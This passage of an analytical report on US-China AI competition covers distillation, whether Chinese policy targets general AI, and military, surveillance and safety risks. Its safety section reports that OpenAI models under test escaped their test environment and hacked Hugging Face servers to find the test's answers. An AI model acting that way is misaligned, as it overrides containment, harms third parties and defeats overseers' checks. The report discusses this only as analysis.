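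A gap of three to ten months is small given the large difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). However, all these comparisons cover only models the public can use, and American companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

### How much does distillation explain?

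One explanation for the small gap is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They paid for each hard answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

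Distillation is common in other countries and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

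Events in autumn 2026 were a rough test of whether Chinese progress depended on copying. After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months, which some observers took as proof that it did. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro later showed they were wrong, because Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place.

Neither reading is very convincing. Two months without a flagship could easily be chance. And since K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, Moonshot could have used American outputs that it, or someone else, had collected before the defences improved. There is no public evidence of what went into that training.

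Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own design, including a new training method and a more efficient form of attention. A developer can't get these by distillation, which passes on a model's answers but not its architecture. A company can still train a better architecture on another model's answers, though, so Moonshot's reply shows only that distillation doesn't explain all of K3's gains. K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also suggests that more than distillation was involved, because a model that only imitated others would be unlikely to beat them all.

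Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models.

To measure the effect of distillation properly, a company would have to train the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. No Chinese company has much reason to publish that comparison. The gap may provide better evidence over the next year or two. If distillation is the main cause and American companies manage to block it, Chinese models should fall steadily further behind. The Shanghai researchers had similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

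## Is general AI a goal of the Chinese state?

Analysts who study the same Chinese policy documents disagree about how much general AI matters to the national leadership, compared with getting today's AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Almost all of them accept that the state pays for some research aimed at general AI.

### Two readings of Chinese policy

CSET thinks the Chinese state is pursuing AGI as well as applying AI throughout society. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, published articles praising China for applying AI throughout society while American companies concentrated on AGI. In a commentary on these articles, CSET agreed that American companies' focus was too narrow but objected that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI".

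In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, calls AGI "a top-priority project" for the Communist Party's planners. Johnson argues that advanced research and wide use of AI support each other, with use bringing growth and political legitimacy and research giving China technology that no foreign government can cut off.

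Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disagrees, arguing in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that China's leaders see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and aren't focused on a race to AGI. Chan was also the lead author of *Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND report that reached the same conclusion. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China's top leaders had yet to make AGI "a national priority or target". They think the race is really between American companies, and that these companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

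These positions overlap more than they seem to. Chan lists several state-run laboratories devoted to general AI, including BIGAI, and CSET accepts that China is ahead in applying AI. CSET mainly defends the claim that the state funds research on general AI, Johnson defends the claim that general AI is a top national priority, and Chan's best arguments are against the claim that China is racing to achieve it first. These claims are separate, and China could, for example, fund general AI for decades without racing.

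The answer may also depend on whom "China" refers to. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, who argue separately about policymakers, AI laboratories and investors. "Beijing" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the national leadership or the city government, which has its own AI policy.

### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo

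The table shows the main documents in the dispute, with "general AI" as the translation of 通用人工智能.

| Date | Document | Source | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories" |
| April 2023 | Report of a Politburo meeting | Party leadership | "attach importance to the development of general AI" |
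| May 2023 | Measures to promote general AI | City of Beijing | "explore new paths to general AI" |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Party leadership | "seize the initiative and win the advantage"; no mention of general AI |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | State Council | Adoption targets; no mention of general AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National legislature | "explore development paths for general AI"; "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" |

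The 2017 reference is one item in a list of research topics, and Chan reasonably calls it a passing mention. Johnson also cites the State Council's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". But in machine learning, generalisation commonly means a system's ability to handle data that was not in its training data, and even a program that reads licence plates needs it. Johnson's account of the plan is also inconsistent, since Johnson quotes 通用人工智能 from it and then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term.

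In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top group of about two dozen officials, that scientists should venture into AI's "uncharted zones". Johnson thinks the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi didn't use the term. Xi's words fit equally well with the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy (2025), which concludes that leaders then understood AI mainly through specific applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

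The Politburo's statement of April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, is more significant. Soon afterwards, Heide described general AI as "a new plank of Chinese industrial policy". It is unclear, however, what the Politburo meant by the term.

People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, explained it in an article later that year. Chan uses the article to support the modest reading, because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which can do only specific tasks. But the passage Chan quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能) and says it makes inferences as a person does. "Strong AI" usually suggests human-level ability or more. The newspaper's example is less advanced than that. It describes a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which an LLM trained on several kinds of data already does to some extent.

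The article therefore gives poor support for translating the term as just "general-purpose AI". It also doesn't show that the Politburo was thinking of a machine equal to the human mind. The leaders may have seen ChatGPT, recognised that one system could now do many jobs, and wanted China to have that too.

### Cities and provinces

Most of the city of Beijing's May 2023 measures deal with computing power, training data, large models, and uses such as medicine and finance. Chan finds them hardly different from support for ordinary AI. The section on "new paths" is an exception, since it backs embodied and brain-inspired systems. A city that only wanted better chatbots would have little reason to support such work, so officials there seem to have taken the goal of general AI seriously, or at least listened to scientists who did.

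Other local governments have used the term more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that drew more than 120 companies. Days later Anhui province co-hosted another, with more than 300 teams, as part of its own three-year plan for general AI. Both competitions were for innovative applications, and Anhui offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province, a common way to attract business. Johnson nevertheless presents both as steps in the rise of AGI as a policy goal. Shanghai was more specific in April 2025, when it listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI.

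Local policy is a poor guide to national priorities, because cities compete for companies and have good reason to adopt a fashionable term. Chongqing has an institute for general AI, but the headline targets in its AI plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal Government, 2026), are a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate above 90 percent for new AI devices and agents.

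### "AI Plus" and large models

Chongqing's 90 percent matches a national target. In its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, the State Council aims for more than 70 percent adoption of such devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

These targets, which Johnson describes as "AGI-linked", measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. If 90 percent of users had agents no better than those of 2025, China would meet the target without getting any closer to general AI.

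Part of Johnson's argument depends on the word 通用 ("general"). In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用大模型 and industry-specific models. The Chinese term just means large models for general use, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's, as opposed to models made for steelworks, say. Johnson takes the instruction as a sign that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy", but a ministry can want factories to use general-use models without wanting a machine that can do everything a person can.

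In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi spoke of seizing the initiative in AI but, as Chan points out, didn't mention AGI. Johnson calls the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, arguing that official language about "new-generation AI" has included generalisable intelligence since 2017. By that reasoning, every official speech about new-generation AI would support Johnson's thesis, so such speeches can't be used to test it.

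### The five-year plan of 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan contains better evidence of a national interest in general AI. The best-known phrase is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, says "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese phrase has no word for "actively".

Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major national policy document, although the State Council had used the same term in 2017. Trivium reads the plan's word "explore" as a hedge. China's leaders may doubt that making current models bigger is the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

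The writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), translates the term as "general-purpose AI". The plan's next sentence supports this translation, because it promotes 通用大模型 alongside industry-specific models, and 通用 in that context plainly means "general-purpose".

But China already had general-purpose models in March 2026, and the planners wanted more companies to use them. The paths to general AI in this sentence are still to be explored, so the term must mean something beyond those models, though it needn't mean human-level intelligence.

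Costigan also thinks this phrase is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI. But the plan's list of frontier research contains a stronger one, in the entry on brain science, which ends with a call to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer commitment than "explore", and Hannas's team has emphasised the brain-inspired route since 2020. This is probably the best single passage supporting CSET's position.

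It is still only one item in a long list. Most of the brain science entry is about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model design and research on making models easier to interpret, and doesn't mention general intelligence. Neither entry has a budget, a deadline or a test of success.

AI as a whole is far more prominent in the plan. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that the first priority is broad use of AI across the economy. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that China's leaders see AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, which suggests that Chan's comparison with the internet may understate how important they think AI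 is. But leaders can expect AI to matter more than the internet did and still care mainly about its uses.

One participant in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that inclusion in the plan matters because the plan's priorities usually affect officials' promotions. If so, officials probably have more reason to promote the use of AI than to pursue general AI, because a superior can check whether a province has reached 90 percent adoption but would struggle to check how well it has explored a path to general AI. According to Costigan, the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year, doesn't mention general AI.

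### Programmes with money behind them

Laboratories, staff and grants are better evidence of what a government wants than phrases in its plans, which are easy to add. Several national programmes explicitly aim to develop general or brain-inspired AI.

In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI, with Zhu Songchun as director, according to a biography of Zhu on the World Robot Conference's website. The same year, the Ministry of Education backed Zhu's scheme to train general AI specialists. Zhu had created general AI classes at Peking University and Tsinghua in 2021.

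In January 2025 the science ministry approved a second national key laboratory, for brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences formed it by combining an existing neuroscience laboratory with teams from CASIA and Shenzhen (Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Its scientists study how the brain forms concepts, generalises and makes flexible decisions, and aim to build AI systems on the same principles.

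The China Brain Project also involves real commitments. Its first call for proposals, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目 2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), offered projects of about five years, with a review halfway through to decide which would keep their support. The organisers planned to fund two projects at once for nine of the 59 topics. But much of this money went to neuroscience and medicine.

These programmes show that central ministries, as well as ambitious cities, fund research aimed at general AI, but not that it is a top priority. China has several hundred national key laboratories, on subjects as varied as crop genetics and coal mining, and nobody outside the government knows what share of its AI spending goes to general AI.

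Computer chips are an example of a top priority for the Chinese state. In the five-year plan, the government promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list, but it comes first in the next one, which covers strategic frontier fields. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China has a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips, in which Huawei coordinates factories and equipment makers, but that the goal for AI "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

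China's chip programme does not show whether the government wants general AI. Chips are what Chinese AI developers lack most, so a government that wanted general AI would start with them, but so would one that wanted a reliable supply for phones, cars and weapons.

### What Chinese companies want

Company leaders state their aims much more plainly than officials do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI was its moonshot. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, says the company exists to find out what AGI is, not just to make money. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, named self-improving AI as one of the company's next projects.

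Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu) of Alibaba has made the most ambitious claims, and he is clearly talking about AGI in the American sense. In a speech in autumn 2025, he described AGI as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities" and said that the industry now saw it as a certainty. He said AI would then advance to superintelligence, which would surpass people and keep improving itself.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI more modestly, as "smart enough to do human work". A system could meet that standard without being conscious or superhuman.

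A company's pursuit of AGI is good evidence of the state's goals only if the state chose that aim or supported the company because of it. Most of these founders would probably want AGI without the state's encouragement, since they compete with American companies that want it and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Johnson notes that the investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua professor, Dai Jifeng, to build an AGI company, and sees this as private investors following the Party's priorities. But an investor who had only noticed DeepSeek's success would have done the same.

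Meetings with national leaders don't settle whether general AI is a state goal either. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang met the founder of MiniMax, another developer with AGI ambitions, in early 2026. But leaders of any country would want to meet the people who run its most successful AI companies.

DeepSeek is stronger evidence that the state wants general AI, because the Asia Society reports that the company is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on the expectation of long-term state support. A government that buys into a company whose founder talks openly about AGI must at least accept that aim, though it may care more about having a national champion that gives good models away. The terms of the investment would help show which matters more, because an owner that wanted general AI would protect long-term research from pressure to make products.

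The state's other incentives have little to do with general AI. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, told the DigiChina forum that the state isn't directing companies to build particular models. It makes some choices cheaper than others. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 110 million yuan would then count as 88 million and beat a foreign bid of 100 million. Local energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

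Zhipu has adapted its models to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, which Sun says is now practically required for large public contracts. Companies qualify for these contracts by using Chinese hardware, regardless of how general their models are.

### What Chinese experts expect

Scientists at Chinese universities and institutes had said that general AI was their aim well before the current boom. Hannas and colleagues drew on such public statements in 2022 when they profiled 30 Chinese institutions engaged in advanced AI research. More recently, CSET has cited Zhang Yaqin, Tan Tieniu and others who think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. These statements are good evidence of what the scientists want but weaker evidence of what the state wants, because scientists who depend on public money have a reason to present their own interests as national ones.

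By 2026 the public discussion had moved to timing and competition. That January, Tsinghua hosted the AGI-Next Frontier Summit, where one of the speakers was Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. Yao said Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes do better, and gave electric cars as an example. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, pointed out that the internet began in the United States but China went on to lead in consumer applications such as WeChat.

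Policy advisers seem less sure that general AI is close. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. Even so, the subject is discussed openly. A think tank under the industry ministry discussed AGI explicitly in a report in January 2026, and in November an essay in the Party journal Qiushi warned of an intelligence explosion.

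If China's leaders share Yao's view, they might want general AI and still decline to race for it, because American companies would pay for the expensive first attempt and Chinese companies could follow. The lack of a crash programme is therefore good evidence that China isn't racing, but much weaker evidence that its leaders don't want general AI. Yao's view also poses a problem for Hannas and Chang, who put great weight on the State Council's 2017 call for a "first-mover advantage", because a country that expects to catch up easily has less need to be first.

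### What would settle the question

Chan has proposed three signs that would indicate China had begun to race. The government would let companies import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, take control of the largest private data centres, and discourage companies from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Chan saw none of these. Officials were limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, Alibaba and Tencent still ran their own data centres, and the state was promoting open models.

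These tests are useful for detecting a race to general AI, but they would miss a slower effort. A government that expected general AI in 2040 might well restrict imports now so that its own chipmakers could supply the computers later. Companies also have their own reasons to change their policies. When Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November 2026, it may only have wanted customers to pay for access.

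Chan's point that officials discuss general AI openly doesn't rule out a secret programme. But a large programme based on LLMs would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce in China. If the state took them, Chinese companies would run short, and outsiders would probably notice. A small brain-inspired project would be much easier to hide.

The two main hypotheses are that general AI is a top priority for the Chinese state and that it is one research bet among many. Data on budgets, computing power and procurement could distinguish between them.

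| Evidence | If general AI is a top priority | If it is one bet among many | What is visible so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | A large national programme with its own money and deadlines | Modest grants spread across many fields | Key laboratories and part of the brain project |
| Computing power | The biggest clusters go to a few laboratories for long-term research | The state pools capacity and makes it cheap for ordinary businesses | Pooling and leasing; studies of very large clusters |
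| Procurement | Contracts pay for progress on broad, unfamiliar tasks | Contracts reward domestic hardware and practical use | A proposed 20 percent preference for domestic products |
| Official targets | Levels of ability that AI must reach | Levels of use | 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |

So far the evidence fits the second hypothesis better on every row. The row on computing power is the most likely to change. The national computing network is a programme to reduce waste. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explained in the DigiChina forum that it is meant to send work to underused data centres. By one Chinese estimate, China's cloud utilisation rate is only about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. But in the five-year plan the government also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". If it builds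 them, giving most of the computing time to BIGAI, CASIA or DeepSeek for work with no immediate customer would be strong evidence for Johnson's view, while renting it to manufacturers would support Chan's.

Budgets may provide an even clearer test. The planners intend to launch a new set of national science and technology "major projects" for 2035 ahead of schedule. China uses such projects for its largest research efforts, so a general AI project with its own budget and a measurable goal would be stronger evidence that the state is pursuing general AI than its current mention in the entry on brain science.

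## What strategic and safety risks are said to follow?

Analysts who follow China's work on general AI warn that an early lead could become permanent, that China could surprise the United States with a different method, and that AI could strengthen both China's armed forces and the Communist Party's grip on society. They also fear that competition will make AI harder to control. Some of these warnings depend on China reaching general AI, while others would hold even if its AI stayed as it is today.

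### Could an early lead become permanent?

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that a first-mover advantage in AI implies "an ever-widening gap" between the leader and less capable nations. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. One country is first to build AI that can do AI research.
2. It uses this AI to build better AI, so its progress speeds up.
3. Other countries can't copy the results quickly enough to keep up.
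4. AI helps to develop other technologies, so the lead spreads to those too.
5. The leader therefore ends up beyond the reach of its competitors.

Chinese developers want AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". But self-improvement alone doesn't make it impossible for rivals to catch up with a leader.

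Suppose AI ability doubles every year in two countries, and one is a year ahead. When the leader's AI scores 8 on some scale, the follower's scores 4. A year later the scores are 16 and 8. The gap has grown from 4 points to 8, but the follower is still one year behind and its AI still scores half as high.

The result changes if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the leader's AI starts at 1 and its doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, while the follower takes the same path three months later. After 21 months, the leader has reached 8 and the follower 4. Six weeks later, the leader has reached 16 and the follower is between 5 and 6. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader's AI is now about three times as good as the follower's, up from twice as good. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal if progress keeps speeding up.

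Computing power limits how long AI can keep speeding up AI research. If researchers spend three weeks planning an experiment and three weeks running it, an AI that plans in a day cuts the cycle from six weeks to a little over three. Going faster requires more chips or experiments that need less computing. Chinese laboratories have worked hard on efficiency because they are short of chips. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had developed a form of attention that needs less computing and memory, and that Z.ai (Zhipu) and others had adopted it, which also shows how quickly a good design can spread to competitors.

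The biggest problem for the argument is that AI advances can be copied. The best public Chinese models are only about three to ten months behind the American ones, and Hannas and Chang themselves call China's ability to acquire foreign technology "a stunning advantage". They also write that "theory cannot be embargoed", which would mean that American scientists could learn from a Chinese breakthrough too.

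Hannas and Chang could reply that China is much better at copying than the United States. They describe a Chinese system of more than 100,000 operatives for acquiring technology, and the United States has nothing similar. A Chinese lead might then last longer than an American one, especially if China stopped sharing its models. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. This argument reasonably supports a longer lead, but not a permanent one.

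For the strategic risks to follow, a lead in AI also has to become a lead in power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that this would not happen automatically. The AI would have to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. If its engineering work cost $300 an hour and a person could do the same work equally well for $100, owning the AI would bring little economic advantage.

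Stokes names five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the resulting political effects. Being first would help more with some of these than with others. Growth depends on how widely businesses use a technology, so a country that invents it later but adopts it faster could gain more. Loss of control would probably harm the leader first. A lead of a few months could matter most in military affairs, but only if the leader could turn its AI into working weapons in that time, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate.

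Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The first-mover argument depends on the third phase being long, or so eventful that its length doesn't matter. Stokes thinks the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. He advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would make little sense if a lead were unbeatable.

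The belief that one country could gain a permanent lead in AI could be dangerous even if it is false. A government that expected its rival to become unbeatable within a year would have a strong reason to sabotage the rival's laboratories before then.

### Could China find a method that others overlook?

Another warning is that the United States has bet on large language models while China also explores brain-inspired and embodied AI. If one of these alternatives worked, China might reach general AI while American analysts were looking elsewhere. For a damaging surprise to happen, another method would have to prove better than today's, China would have to develop it first, and the United States would have to miss it or fail to catch up before it mattered. The probability of such a surprise is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones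 have been met.

An analyst who puts the probabilities of the three conditions at 20, 30 and 25 percent gets a risk of 1.5 percent (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25). Another who puts all three at 50 percent gets 12.5 percent. These invented figures show how moderate disagreements about each condition can produce a roughly eightfold disagreement about the risk.

The recent success of LLM-based systems makes it seem less likely that another method will prove better, though their weaknesses in continual learning and physical work leave room for one. In the survey for CSET's 2020 study, 74 percent of Chinese AI scientists thought brain-inspired AI, one such alternative, would lead to general AI, as did 83 percent of the specialists in it. But the specialists, who knew the laboratory problems best and had the most reason to be hopeful, expected it to take more than ten years.

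China has some unusual advantages in brain research. Hannas and Chang describe its near monopoly on laboratory monkeys, which most scientists in the field consider essential. Several foreign scientists have moved work to China, and a primate brain research centre there cost $106 million. Hannas and Chang acknowledge in a note that findings about monkeys don't always apply to people, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

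The United States has also pursued more than one method. Its intelligence research agency, IARPA, was seeking partners for a brain-inspired AI programme in January 2015, more than a year before China approved its brain project. The country with the best LLMs might also be the first to find whatever replaces them, since AI agents can now do original mathematics and might help design a new kind of AI.

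The chance of missing a breakthrough is hard to estimate. Hannas and colleagues admitted that they might have overlooked one "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". A method that needed few chips would be especially easy to hide. It would also be easy to copy once it became known, because rivals could run it on computers they already had.

In 2021 Hannas and Chang thought China was unlikely to reach AGI through brain-inspired AI within five years, and they had found no sign of a breakthrough in the key areas. Their forecast has held up. SpikingBrain, the best-documented attempt since, still scores lower than ordinary LLMs on most tests.

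### What would the Chinese military gain?

The military argument doesn't depend on general AI. Daniel Remler of CNAS makes a strong version of it in *Red Lines* (2026). China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to fight what they call "intelligentized" wars, in which AI helps commanders decide faster. Chinese companies build increasingly capable AI and can't refuse the Party's requests for help. Progress in civilian AI could therefore shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan.

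To test this, it helps to separate three kinds of work that warnings about Chinese AI often mix together.

| Kind of work | Example | Military significance |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | BIGAI's virtual child; brain implants for patients | Might produce useful methods later |
| Dual-use research | Language models and BCIs at a laboratory with a military director | Shows military interest, but not a working system |
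| Systems in use | Chinese AI models in cyberattacks | A present danger that doesn't require general AI |

Remler's legal evidence is about moving work from the top of this table to the bottom. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence, and its military-civil fusion policy aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology. But Remler concedes that "practical friction slows adoption". An army with a legal right to a company's model still has to connect it to its own radios and weapons, train it on military data and persuade officers to trust it.

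Chinese defence experts have complained about these problems themselves. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of their journal articles for a 2024 report and found worries about military data, sensors, communications networks and testing. Experts who want bigger budgets have a reason to stress such problems, so their complaints may overstate the PLA's weakness, just as official plans may overstate its strength.

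The best-documented example of dual-use research is at Qiyuan Lab in Beijing, described in China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. The lab's leader, Liao Xiangke, is a PLA major general and machine learning expert who also oversees a series of supercomputers at China's National University of Defense Technology. The lab has between 1,000 and 2,000 staff. It had set up a "bio-intelligence" department by early 2023 and has since advertised many jobs related to brain-computer interfaces. In March 2025 it was looking for brain imaging interns and a supervisor for an animal testing facility.

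Job advertisements are good evidence of what a laboratory wants to do, since hiring costs money, but they don't show what it has achieved. Few of Qiyuan's staff name their employer on a Chinese networking site, which could mean that their work is sensitive. In November 2024 Liao, a general with access to brain researchers and supercomputers, named LLMs as the laboratory's main focus. This counts against the idea that the PLA is relying on an overlooked route to general AI.

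BCIs are still too slow to control weapons well, and monitoring pilots' alertness is a more realistic use. Hannas and Chang are more concerned about a closer merger of people and machines. They quote Ming Dong, the leading author in CSET's BCI corpus, who said the future lay in "making AI a part of human beings". Such a merger would matter militarily if it made soldiers think better, but nobody has shown how to do that.

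Faster decisions are a more immediate prospect. Another article in China Brief's March 2025 issue reports analysts' view that small drones have shortened the time between finding a target and striking it. China's leaders are watching such changes closely. Trivium China reported that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in April 2026 about the use of AI for intelligence, targeting and "cognitive warfare" in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Chen's article shows what China has learned from other countries' wars, but it isn't evidence of what China's own forces can do.

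Speed also makes errors more dangerous. Suppose an AI checks 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and judges 99 percent of each kind correctly. It finds 99 of the targets but also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless objects, so half of its alerts are wrong. An officer who might catch these mistakes in ten minutes probably wouldn't catch them in ten seconds.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of present use. Remler says that Chinese AI systems already power campaigns against American infrastructure. He also reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That is mainly a danger to the agents' users, and the ratio doesn't show how often the agents comply, because it could mean 12 percent versus 1 percent, or 60 percent versus 5 percent. Remler rightly argues that analysts should measure Chinese systems' capabilities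 in absolute terms, and the underlying percentages would be more useful for that.

### Would general AI tighten the Party's control?

Remler argues that AI makes it possible to control 1.4 billion people on a scale no human bureaucracy could match. Chinese rules require public AI services to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to produce content that undermines state power. Developers must register their products and pass a security assessment before release, and the authorities can demand access to training data and model parameters. If everyone in China came to depend on AI that obeyed these rules, the Party could shape what people learn as well as monitor them.

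The rules are real, but surveillance and censorship worked before general AI, so the question is how much control it would add. It would be better at interpreting context. A keyword filter misses a joke that calls a leader by a harmless nickname, while a more general system might recognise it. Such a system could also read every message in a city, which would otherwise take an enormous number of censors.

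A chatbot that refuses a question is very different from an agent that acts on political values. Zhu Songchun's theory gives agents values of their own, which designers can adjust. If designers rewarded an agent for social order instead of a tidy room, it might report a protest without being told to. There is no public evidence that BIGAI or the developers of the Wuhan city simulator have built such an agent.

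Remler also warns that Chinese models carry the Party's ideology abroad. How much this matters depends on how the models are used. A foreign company that uses one to write software may never encounter that ideology, but a school that uses one to teach history probably will. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it further to change its answers, though most users won't.

Party officials don't seem confident that AI will strengthen their control. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin's second essay, published in September 2026, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) explains that the biggest concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence campaigns could undermine. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi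 face à l’IA* (2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. That need could lead officials to deploy AI widely to watch people, or to hold back systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

### Could competition make AI harder to control?

Hannas and Chang say that China's brain-inspired research "raises the bar on AI safety". The broader argument is that advanced AI could escape human control, that developers racing each other take fewer precautions, and that a strong Chinese programme intensifies the race.

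An incident in July 2026 made the danger of escape more concrete. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety limits but had not given them direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and hacked into its servers to look for it. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, compared the models to a pupil who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The harm came from the models pursuing the goal they had been given and did not require malice.

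Competition puts more pressure on a company to reduce precautions when its nearest rival is close. If safety tests take six months, a company with a ten-month lead can finish them and still release its model first, but one with a two-month lead must skip some tests or lose its lead. The leading American companies' nearest rivals are usually other American companies, so much of this pressure would exist without China.

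China probably has more influence on governments. Officials in Washington may reject a safety law because they fear it would help Chinese companies, while officials in Beijing see American calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Each government can then point to the other as a reason not to act.

Some of the Chinese research raises its own safety questions. Zhu thinks real AGI must set its own tasks, but an agent that does so is harder to supervise than a chatbot that waits for instructions. The scientists disagree about the risks. Huang Tiejun told a conference in 2019 that people should build superintelligence, since machines would surpass them sooner or later, "so why wait?" Zeng Yi argued that year that some general ability could make AI safer, because narrow systems also fail in unexpected situations.

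### How do Chinese authorities see the danger?

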